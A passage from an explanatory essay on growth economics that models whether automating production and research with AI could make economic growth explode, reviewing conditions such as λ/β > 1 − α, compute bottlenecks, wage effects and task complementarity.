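| $115,000 | $15,000 of computing, plus a $100,000 robot | 83% | 7% |
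| $150,000 | Ten times as much computing as the original estimate | 100% | 6% |

The estimate of how much computation the brain does is the weakest input. Carlsmith's range extends to 10^16 calculations a second, ten times the best guess. If that figure is right, the economy would have to save everything it produced, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at the prices they used. But if chips keep improving at the rates above, they will be ten times cheaper in seven or eight years, so needing more computation would more likely delay explosive growth than rule it out.

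The calculation also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. It could be much less efficient, but it could also be better. Developers can copy the most capable system as often as they like and spread the cost of training it over all the copies, which they can't do with people.

The estimate does not include robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a 2015 price of about $100,000 for a spot-welding robot. If every digital worker needed one, the economy would have to save 83 percent of its output, or 56 percent if half of them did. *The industrial explosion* suggests that robot technology may double in efficiency every one to four years. Even at the slowest of these rates, $15,000 in 2026 would buy the equivalent of a $100,000 robot from 2015. But a welding robot can do only a few jobs, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a machine as versatile as a person.

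Depreciation and delay make the condition harder to meet. If all capital, including chips, lost 30 percent of its value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, a typical delay of a little over three years between investment and working machines reduces growth from 30 percent to less than 19 percent, though they regard the effect as small enough to ignore.

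The calculation shows that explosive growth is possible without new ideas, but only if several uncertain numbers are favourable. In the last two rows of the table, even 5 percent depreciation would leave growth of only 1 or 2 percent a year.

### Would more machine workers make people richer?

The model also treats an additional digital worker like an additional person. When the population and the capital stock both double, the extra output goes to extra customers for the same kinds of goods. Digital workers add to production without adding customers, so each person would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in the objection that raising consumption per person may be harder than supplying more people with what they already buy.

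They answer that incomes already vary enormously. In most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times, without any new technology. That leaves room for a long period of rapid growth. At 30 percent a year, output takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold.

But rich people also pay for things that more workers cannot supply, such as a house in a particular place. Once everyone could afford what the richest buy today, further growth would depend on better products. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI could not also speed up research. The objection is therefore stronger against decades of explosive growth than against a few years of it.

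### Wages and labour's share

Labour's share of income falls whenever capital is a gross substitute for labour and grows much faster than the workforce. Wages can still rise, because they depend on total output as well as on labour's share of it. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 and investment in machines raises output a hundredfold, labour's share falls to a tenth of what it was, but wages rise tenfold. Wages rise because people are still useful for what they do differently from machines. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more of them leaves wages unchanged.

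Wages can also fall. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, investors can buy either robots or equipment that people use. As robots improve, investors buy more robots and less equipment, which makes workers less productive. With α at one third, wages rise only if technology in the industries that employ people improves more than half as fast as robots do.

In Korinek and Suh's model of the transition to full automation, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over the least demanding first. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. The collapse comes when so few tasks still require people that some workers must compete directly with machines. With the values used in the simulation, the final wage is about 64 percent below the initial one. If full automation takes five years, wages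 collapse after about three.

If some tasks always remain for people, however, wages depend on whether investment can keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow for ever if machines take over up to 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and faster automation within this range makes them grow faster. Between 9 and 18 percent, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 percent wages eventually fall to the same low level as under full automation. Wages can also recover from a sudden burst of automation. In one simulation they collapse, then begin to rise around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

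Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages a firm prediction, but not the size of any later fall. Different versions of the model fit today's data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. A limited supply of land or minerals would make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh give such an input a weight of 10 percent, wages peak after about ten years even though some tasks always remain for people.

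In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, but income per person can still rise rapidly if people own a constant share of the capital. Who receives that income would then depend on who owns the machines.

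## Would automating research alone make growth explode?

Now suppose instead that machines can do all research, but people still have to make the goods. Scarce labour then limits what the economy can produce with existing technology, but no longer limits research. Output still feeds back into growth, because a richer economy can buy more research machines.

### The race between λ and β

Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for this loop to speed up. Capital and labour remain complements in production, so output is roughly proportional to A L. Machines replace people in the equation for ideas, which becomes

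g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the economy spends a constant share of its output on research machines, K grows in step with A L. Hence

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β) L^λ

With a constant population, the path of growth depends on the exponent of A. If λ is greater than β, better technology raises the growth rate and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant. If β is greater, growth fades, though more slowly than with human researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter of its previous level, compared with an eighth with human researchers.

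The usual estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is one third, far below the required 1. On that estimate, automating research alone would not keep growth going with a constant population, let alone make it explode. If population grows at rate n, growth is steady when (β − λ) g_A = λn, so

g_A = λn/(β − λ)

If λ/β is one third, automation raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2, which is from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent a year. The gain is much larger when the ratio is closer to 1. At three fifths, growth rises from 0.6n to 1.5n, and at nine tenths, from 0.9n to 9n.

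### A surge of virtual researchers

Growth could still be very fast for a while, because the number of researchers could jump. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, and Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power is right, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

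The figure assumes that every chip works on research. It would fall to 1 million if the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith's best guess. The first capable systems may also be much less efficient than the brain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

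The table shows what a sudden and lasting increase in research effort would do if technology had been growing by 1 percent a year. The ratio λ/β is one third throughout, but the last two columns assume that researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

| Increase in research effort | Average growth over ten years (λ = 1, β = 3) | Growth at the end | Average growth over ten years (λ = ½, β = 1½) | Growth at the end |
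|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.7% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 100-fold | 12% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 1,000-fold | 21% | 3.3% | 12% | 5.5% |

Even after a thousandfold increase, growth exceeds 30 percent for one year at most. The size of the surge depends heavily on λ itself, but the data behind the one-third estimate identify only the ratio of λ to β.

If research effort instead kept doubling every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has done, technology growth would eventually reach 32 percent a year and stay there for as long as the doubling continued. There is some room for this because spending on information processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US output and could rise several times over. After that, the number of virtual researchers could grow only as fast as the economy, plus any gains from better chips and software. Trammell and Korinek think the surge might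 still become permanent, because it would bring forward the invention of machines that can make goods without people.

### Why one third may be too low for machines

The estimate of one third comes from human researchers, and both λ and β may be different for machines. A larger research budget today pays for more people, whose separate brains can communicate only slowly. A larger AI budget could instead pay for one bigger system. Trammell and Korinek compare the human case to a population whose members each need their own farm and can never gather in laboratories or cities. If integrated systems waste less effort, λ is higher.

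β may be lower for a related reason. In a model by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues, researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas, and ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only small combinations. A growing AI system would not have this fixed limit. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement.

Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of three fifths does rest on data. If research effort, corrected for the falling average ability of researchers, grew only a little more than half as fast as the usual figures suggest, the ratio rises from one third to three fifths, which is still less than 1. A laboratory using AI could avoid the decline in average ability by copying its best model.

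The ratio is much higher for the technologies that make AI cheaper. It is about 5 for computer chips, and Eth and Davidson cite similar figures based on research spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending halved the cost of computing about seven times for hardware in general, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Discoveries in other industries may have inflated all these figures. But if the ratio is 5, better chips alone could make growth explode even if machines did only part of the chip research, as long as the work left to people did not become a bottleneck.

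### Software that improves itself

Better AI software would let the same chips run more virtual researchers, who could then improve the software further, without any new factories. Eth and Davidson explain this loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computer can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

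If each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much work as the one before, which corresponds to a λ/β of 1, the doublings all take the same time. At 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, and at 3 it takes 37 percent less time. Researchers have estimated the ratio by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. They often measure improvement by how much less computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score on a test.

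Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for chess programs. Their rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds gives 4, because efficiency rose by 28 percent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7 percent. Their best guess for AI is between 1 and 4, which includes an allowance for gains that efficiency tests miss, such as new abilities. They think these gains might double the figure, but that is a judgement, and most of the direct estimates are closer to 1.

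Tadepalli (2026) gives a more recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper combines four measures of how fast AI has become cheaper to run or train at a given level of performance, which together imply a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year. The staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.9 for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data are weak, that the models are misspecified, and that targeted experiments are the best way to learn more.

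| Field | Estimate of λ/β | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.33 | Productivity and research spending |
| Whole economy, adjusted for ability (Ekerdt and Wu) | 0.6 | Productivity and the combined ability of researchers |
| Computer chips | 5 | Chip density and research effort |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | Efficiency and number of researchers |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Efficiency and number of researchers |
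| AI software (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | Efficiency and laboratory staff |

Tadepalli also asks what happens if people keep some research tasks. An explosion then requires a second condition, that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli measures this by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Each doubling of that length would automate about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. On the central estimates, AI easily meets the second condition and only just meets the first. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so poor.

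### From better AI to faster economic growth

Explosive progress in AI software would not automatically make output explode. In this scenario people still make the goods, so output per person can grow only as fast as technology in the wider economy, where λ/β is about one third. For that technology to improve by 30 percent a year, research effort would have to multiply by 2.2 every year. An explosion in the number of virtual researchers could supply this effort, but much research also needs equipment and materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, based on labour's share of research spending. If physical inputs stayed fixed, the amount of thinking would have to roughly triple every year for the same 30 percent improvement.

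Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these connections between fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which they presented in April 2025 as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

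A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Let research in each field combine people and machines with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and let b be the machines' weight, or the automated share. The machines' research capacity depends on software, on chips and on how many chips the economy can afford, which grows with technology in general. With a constant population, growth explodes if

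b_S (λ/β)_S + b_C (λ/β)_C + b_G (λ/β)_G > 1

where S stands for software, C for chips and G for the general economy. If machines do only general research, and software and chips stand still, this is Trammell and Korinek's condition again.

Suppose that λ/β for software is 0.9, slightly too low for an explosion through software alone. If machines do all software research and 5 percent of the research in the other two fields, the sum is 0.9 + 0.25 + 0.02, or 1.17, and growth explodes. The 0.25 comes from chips, where the ratio is 5 and so even a little automation matters. If the true ratio for chips were 1, the sum would be 0.97 and growth would eventually fade.

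Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation based on trends in AI progress. If machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, their equations reach infinity within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The result shows that an explosion doesn't require machines to do everything, but the six-year figure depends on ratios that nobody has measured well.

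Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 percent that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The estimates are about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips alone. These estimates are about AI progress, and economic output could grow much more slowly.

### Would experiments run short of computing power?

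Most estimates for software attribute all the progress to researchers. But AI companies were also buying far more computing power, which they used to test ideas. If virtual researchers multiply while the supply of chips stays fixed, they may have more ideas than they can test.

How serious this would be depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for an explosion with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the researchers' weight has to exceed β. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find. They consider that implausible.

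To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying a lot more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this basis, they put σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As models grow, each experiment takes more computing power, so it may not get cheaper even when chips do. In this version σ is about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments, and software progress could not explode on its own.

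The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

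Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and virtual researchers could plan experiments better and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Still, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of λ/β for software to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, which makes an explosion much less certain. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so its 49 percent figure doesn't reflect this problem.

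Whitfill has since worked on a broader study of how AI might speed up AI research. In a note on that study, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), he and a co-author consider shortages of data, computing and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This conclusion is reasonable, since the available estimates point in opposite directions, but they do not rule out a quick end to the acceleration either. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviews such notes less than its research papers.

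### What more researchers cannot speed up

Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last. There may therefore be a maximum growth rate that adding researchers cannot raise. Trammell and Korinek write this as g_A ∝ f(L), where f rises with the number of researchers but levels off. If the maximum is 4 percent a year, automating research could raise growth to 4 percent at most.

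This view also fits the historical record, since growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose. Semi-endogenous theory attributes the same facts to ideas getting harder to find. Estimates of λ/β can't show which explanation is right, because the ratio can be one third whether λ and β are both large or both close to zero. If both are close to zero, even an enormous number of virtual researchers would barely raise growth.

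But AI might raise the maximum. A machine that does a month's thinking in a day shortens every step that consists of thought, though not a clinical trial or the time a crop takes to grow. Training a new AI model is an intermediate case. It can take months, but Eth and Davidson point out that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make a model ten times larger and finish in a third of the time.

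Research may also need data that only economic activity can provide. Trammell and Korinek note that language models improved quickly once developers learned to use the vast store of text on the internet. Further progress may require data on what people learn as they work. If such data are essential and accumulate in proportion to output, they will eventually limit how fast virtual researchers can make progress. Growth then explodes only if λ exceeds β in the economy as a whole, however quickly chips and software improve. This matters less in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check a result without observing the economy.

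Finally, researchers can use up the ideas in a field. Economists call this *fishing out*, after a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Tadepalli's two examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Each brought a large gain that developers cannot repeat. The models in this literature allow for fishing out through β, but they usually hold β constant, which assumes that ideas get harder to find at a steady rate and never run out.

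That cannot stay true forever for software on a fixed set of chips, because there must be some best possible program, and near that point no amount of research would bring another doubling. Eth and Davidson accept this but see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. They expect developers to train the first AI capable of doing all AI research with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. They also warn that past data may understate how quickly ideas run out, because researchers could look for easy gains at each new scale while computing power was growing, but could not do so with fixed hardware.

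If AI software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching its limit, technology would grow very quickly for a short time and then much more slowly, roughly as in the last row of the table of research surges.

### Would anyone pay for the research?

Companies do research to earn profits, and a new invention can destroy the profits from the previous one. Economists call this *creative destruction*. In some growth models, it limits growth even when resources for research are plentiful. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* contrasts this with the usual semi-endogenous view, in which rich countries already grow about as fast as they can. In that view, relieving the shortage of researchers therefore speeds up growth dramatically.

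Suppose an invention costs $100 million to develop and earns $20 million a year until a rival replaces it. With an interest rate of 5 percent, developing it pays only if the chance of replacement is no more than 15 percent a year. If AI adds millions of virtual researchers but inventions cost as much to develop as before, companies have no reason to use all of those researchers, because more research would shorten the life of each invention until it no longer covered its cost.

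But if AI halves the cost of the invention, companies can accept a 35 percent chance of being replaced each year, and inventions will arrive more than twice as fast. Creative destruction therefore cannot prevent an explosion if discoveries keep getting cheaper relative to the profits they bring. Cheap virtual researchers lower the cost of discoveries, while fishing out raises it. Creative destruction also has less effect on research funded by governments or charities.

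Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI slows growth or even ends it while people still do part of the research. In their model, innovation takes two steps and AI speeds up only one of them. Rivals then copy or replace inventions sooner, which reduces the reward for the human work in the other step, so companies invest less in it.

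## What happens if both production and research are automated?

If machines can do both production and research, better technology raises output, the extra output buys more machines, and those machines make goods and discover better technology. Trammell and Korinek expect AI to have its most radical effects on growth in this case. If machines do only the research, output and the research budget grow slowly because people still have to make the goods. Output can grow quickly if machines do only the production, but technology still improves only as fast as human researchers can manage.

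### Reaching infinity on a finite date

The simplest version of this loop has only one equation, the one for hyperbolic growth with technology in place of output. Suppose that the number of research machines rises in proportion to technology, and choose units so that the equation needs no constant:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

The growth rate of technology is then A^φ, which rises as technology advances if φ (phi) is above zero. In this version, φ equals 1 − β when λ is 1, so growth accelerates only if β is below 1, meaning that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly.

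Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and adding up from date 0, when technology is at A₀, to date t gives

A^(−φ) = A₀^(−φ) − φt

The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(φA₀^φ)

A^(−φ) is zero only when A is infinite, so technology passes every finite level before t*. The initial growth rate is A₀^φ, so the time to infinity is 1/(φ × initial growth rate). If technology initially grows at 2 percent a year, it reaches infinity after 50 years if φ is 1 and after 100 years if φ is 0.5.

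Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Futurists use the word "singularity" more loosely. Aghion and colleagues note that Vernor Vinge seems to have predicted infinite intelligence at a finite date, while Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, seems to mean growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite.

### When is the loop strong enough?

The one-equation version leaves out the production of goods. Trammell and Korinek add it back with two equations:

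Y ∝ A K^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ

Here α is the combined exponent on *all* inputs to production that can be accumulated. Today capital is the only such input, and α is about one third. Once machines can replace workers, α also includes labour's two thirds and excludes only inputs that can't be increased, such as land.

If the economy invests a constant share of its output, capital grows roughly in step with output. Replacing Y with K in the first equation gives K ∝ A K^α, and so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the second equation gives

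g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is above zero, which means

λ/β > 1 − α

When λ/β is 0.32, growth becomes hyperbolic if α is above 0.68, and one third is far below that. With α at one third, λ at 1 and a constant population, technology that starts out growing at 1 percent a year is growing at only about 0.4 percent a century later, even though machines do all the research.

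Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same threshold by a different route. They measure research effort by spending, and they let the economy divide its investment between research and other inputs. They find that output reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ/β and α add up to more than 1. In their model, the growth rate eventually rises at least in proportion to output raised to the power

(λ/β + α − 1)/(1/β + α)

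With α at 1, λ at 1 and λ/β at 0.32, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.24, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18 percent. In Roodman's model of the past 12,000 years, each doubling raises it by almost half. With production and research both automated, growth would therefore accelerate less with each doubling than in Roodman's model, though output might double much faster.

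Kremer's condition for accelerating growth in a farming economy has the same form, with people in place of machines and the exponent on land, ν, in place of 1 − α.

### Why ideas can get harder to find without stopping growth

The threshold already accounts for a common objection to explosive growth, that each improvement in technology takes more research than the last. With λ/β at 0.32, each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the research effort needed to maintain its growth rate by about 3.1 percent. Technology therefore keeps growing at the same rate or faster only if a 1 percent improvement also leads to at least 3.1 percent more research machines.

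If α, capital's share of income, is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to only 1.5 percent more machines, so growth slows. If α is 0.9, the same improvement leads to 10 percent more, because each extra machine produces almost as much as the last and the extra output can be invested in more machines. Research effort then grows more than three times as fast as it must to keep growth steady, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

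The result depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. If researchers' ability has fallen as much as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, λ/β is 0.6 and the threshold for α drops to 0.4. If past automation made research effort grow faster than Bloom and colleagues measured, β could be between 5 and 6, which would raise the threshold to at least 0.8. With the estimates for corn, the threshold would be between 0.78 and 0.86.

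Erdil and Besiroglu think the difficulty of research is very unlikely (which they define as a probability of 1 to 10 percent) to prevent explosive growth. One of their reasons is that cheap digital workers could produce explosive growth without new ideas. That argument depends on machine costs, which are very uncertain, so it supports their conclusion less than they suggest. But even with a threshold of 0.86, growth could accelerate if machines can do nearly all the work.

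### If people keep some of the work

Aghion and colleagues show that growth can reach infinity without complete automation, provided that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do, and b the share of research tasks. Their condition, with the exponent on A in production set to 1, is

b/β × 1/(1−α) > 1

If machines do all the research, b = 1 and the condition becomes the earlier one with λ = 1. In the chapter's example, machines do half the tasks in both sectors and β = 1/2, so the product is 2 and growth explodes. With β = 3, growth would explode only if machines did more than three quarters of the tasks in both sectors.

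More automation in one sector can partly make up for less in the other. If machines do 90 percent of production, they need to do only a little over 30 percent of research, but if they do 70 percent of production, they need to do 90 percent of research. If people do all the production (α = 0), no amount of research automation is enough at this β.

Capital falls behind output when growth accelerates, so the assumption that the two keep pace is only a shortcut. A proper proof has to track capital and technology separately. The proof in the 2019 chapter took this approach, but its last step was wrong. Trammell found the error and gave a correct proof, which confirmed the original condition.

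Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote in December 2025. It replaces technology and capital with two new variables, a = A^β and k = K^(1−α). Leaving out depreciation, their equations are

da/dt ∝ k^m and dk/dt ∝ a^n

with m = b/(1−α) and n = 1/β. The change of variables removes the diminishing returns from each equation, so the speed of each variable depends only on the level of the other. Combining the two equations shows that, once a is large enough, da/dt is at least a constant times a^η, where

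η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This has the same form as the simplest version of the loop, with η in place of 1 + φ. Technology reaches infinity at a finite date if η is above 1, which happens exactly when mn is above 1. The product mn is the left side of the condition in the 2019 chapter. Depreciation does not change the result, because the extra investment eventually outgrows it.

The product, called "loop gain" in the proof, measures how much further improvement in technology an initial improvement produces through its effects on output, machines and research. With α at one third, b at 1 and β at 3, a 1 percent improvement leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and the effect dies out. With α at 0.9 and the other values unchanged, it leads to a further 3.3 percent, and each round is larger than the last.

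### How high would α be?

Building an exact copy of a factory doubles total output, so the exponents on all physical inputs should add up to 1. If machines can replace people in all production, α falls short of 1 only by the sum of the exponents on inputs in fixed supply.

Natural resources are the main candidate for an input that cannot be accumulated. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise in it, which suggests an α of about 0.95. Roodman gives natural resources a weight of one tenth, for an α of 0.9. Even in Hanson's deliberately conservative model, the exponents on computers and other capital add up to 0.77 once computers replace labour.

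Erdil and Besiroglu also cite statistical studies of how output responds when labour and capital increase together. They judge that these studies put α well above 0.68. But the studies describe economies in which land and energy were rarely the main limit on output, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that α could be lower if other inputs became scarce.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.68 allows for some tasks that machines cannot do. If natural resources have a weight of 5 percent and machines do all the research, people could keep production tasks with a combined weight of up to 27 percent. This holds only if the Cobb-Douglas form is right.

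### The three cases compared

A worked example shows how automating one sector differs from automating both. Suppose a machine produces half its own value in a year, the economy saves 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Technology initially improves by 1 percent a year, λ is 1, λ/β is 0.32, and the population is constant. In the cases with automated production, α is 1.

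| What machines do | Condition for growth to keep accelerating | Output growth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology keeps improving | 6% at first, 11% after a century |
| All research | λ/β > 1 | 1% at first, 0.3% after a century |
| Both | λ/β > 1 − α | 6% at first, 30% after about 40 years |

The research row leaves out the initial surge from a sudden increase in virtual researchers. When machines do only production, growth keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because the number of human researchers is constant and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

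When machines do both production and research, growth is no faster at the start, because it comes almost entirely from building more machines. It then speeds up as research effort rises along with output. Growth passes 30 percent after about 40 years, and output in the model becomes infinite little more than a decade later. If a machine produces output worth its full value each year, rather than half, growth starts at 16 percent and passes 30 percent after about 14 years. Although growth is certain to explode in the model, the date depends heavily on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

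Acceleration does not require λ to be large. Research may have a maximum speed that adding researchers cannot raise. Trammell and Korinek find that even in that case, automating both sectors makes the growth rate rise without limit, although output stays finite at every date.

### Does a prediction of infinite output discredit the model?

Infinite output is impossible, so one could argue that any model predicting it must be wrong. Davidson replies that a model can be useful long before the point where it must fail, and that some models predict explosive growth without output ever becoming infinite. One example is a model in which machines do all the production and technology improves at a steady rate.

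These replies answer the objection as it stands. The threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent a year, not infinity, so the equations need to hold only until growth reaches that rate. But output may still have to increase a great deal first. In the worked example, it rises about 180-fold before growth passes 30 percent. If machines can produce output equal to their full value in a year, it has to rise only about 18-fold. The first case requires far more confidence in the model than the second.

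Satisfying the condition is also not enough to make explosive growth likely. In the simplest version of the loop, growth is proportional to A^φ, where A is the level of technology. Raising growth from 2 percent to 30 percent therefore requires technology to increase 15-fold if φ is 1, 225-fold if φ is 0.5, and more than 500-billion-fold if φ is 0.1. An economy just above the threshold could easily run into physical limits before its growth became explosive.

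### How far can the estimates be stretched?

The λ/β value of 0.32 comes from a period when US research effort rose by a little over 4 percent a year. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, research effort might rise about seven times as fast. Nobody knows whether λ/β would stay the same at that pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two relevant measurements among its open questions: the return to research when an economy is not growing steadily, and whether the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds once economic feedback is included.

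There is also little direct evidence for the loop. Davidson points out that during the recent period of steady growth, labour could not be increased by investing output, so that period does not test what the models predict when it can be. The only earlier test is the acceleration in growth before 1880, for which the data are poor. Erdil and Besiroglu find the argument from increasing returns moderately strong but warn that it applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

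Both derivations also assume that people invest a constant share of output, but people might save less as they get richer. Trammell and Korinek show that with fully automated production and steadily improving machines, lower saving would not normally stop growth from accelerating, because the return on saving rises so quickly. It could do so only if people became less willing to postpone consumption as their consumption grew.

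Another simplification is that the economy produces a single good. Statisticians measure growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by averaging the growth rates of many goods, weighted by spending on each. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that measured growth can slow even when an economy's capacity to produce accelerates greatly. For example, if the output of some goods doubles every year but they account for only a tenth of spending, and the output of everything else grows by 1 percent, GDP grows by about 11 percent. An economy could therefore meet the condition for hyperbolic growth in production and research without its measured GDP growth exceeding 30 percent a year.

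The most doubtful assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. If natural resources are harder to replace than that, output will eventually depend on how fast technology makes better use of them. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would then slow in the long run if λ is below β, even with everything automated. But the slowdown would begin only after the resource share of income had risen enough to reverse the condition. With λ/β at 0.32, the share would have to rise from less than 5 percent to about 32 percent, so a long period of accelerating growth could come first.

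Tasks that people still do pose the same problem. The Cobb-Douglas condition can be met with people doing up to a quarter of the work in both sectors, but if tasks are complements, even a small share of human work can hold growth back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which treats tasks as complements, growth does accelerate, but they call the acceleration "remarkably slow".

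## Could a few hard-to-improve tasks hold growth back?

When tasks are complements, output depends most on the essential tasks that improve least, however cheap the others become. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the standard example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 1993 Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea, which has become the main objection within growth theory to the prediction of explosive growth from AI.

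Aghion and colleagues give two examples. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the 1940s, yet economic growth has not sped up. And thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat a power plant can turn into electricity. A plant that already converted 60 percent could increase the electricity it gets from the same fuel by at most two thirds.

The first example shows that enormous progress at some tasks need not raise growth, though Jones suggests in slides from May 2026 that growth might have slowed without computers. The second example is about how much electricity each unit of fuel yields, not the number of power plants. A limit on that yield would hold back growth only if fuel, or the work of building and running plants, also stayed scarce.

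Computers' share of income provides more direct evidence. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that the share in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. One would expect such a decline if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were below 1.

They also consider an extreme case in which AI can supply unlimited amounts of software, which makes up about 2 percent of US output. Total output would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. If AI could supply unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to earn a third of all income, output would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3.

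### What if machines do almost everything?

Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains from almost the same equation. Let f be the share of tasks that people still do (1 − b in the earlier notation). At first every task gets the same amount of input, I, so output is A I. Then machines make the other tasks almost free.

Because ρ is negative, a task that machines can do in unlimited quantity drops out of the sum and no longer limits output. The workers and equipment that it used to need move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

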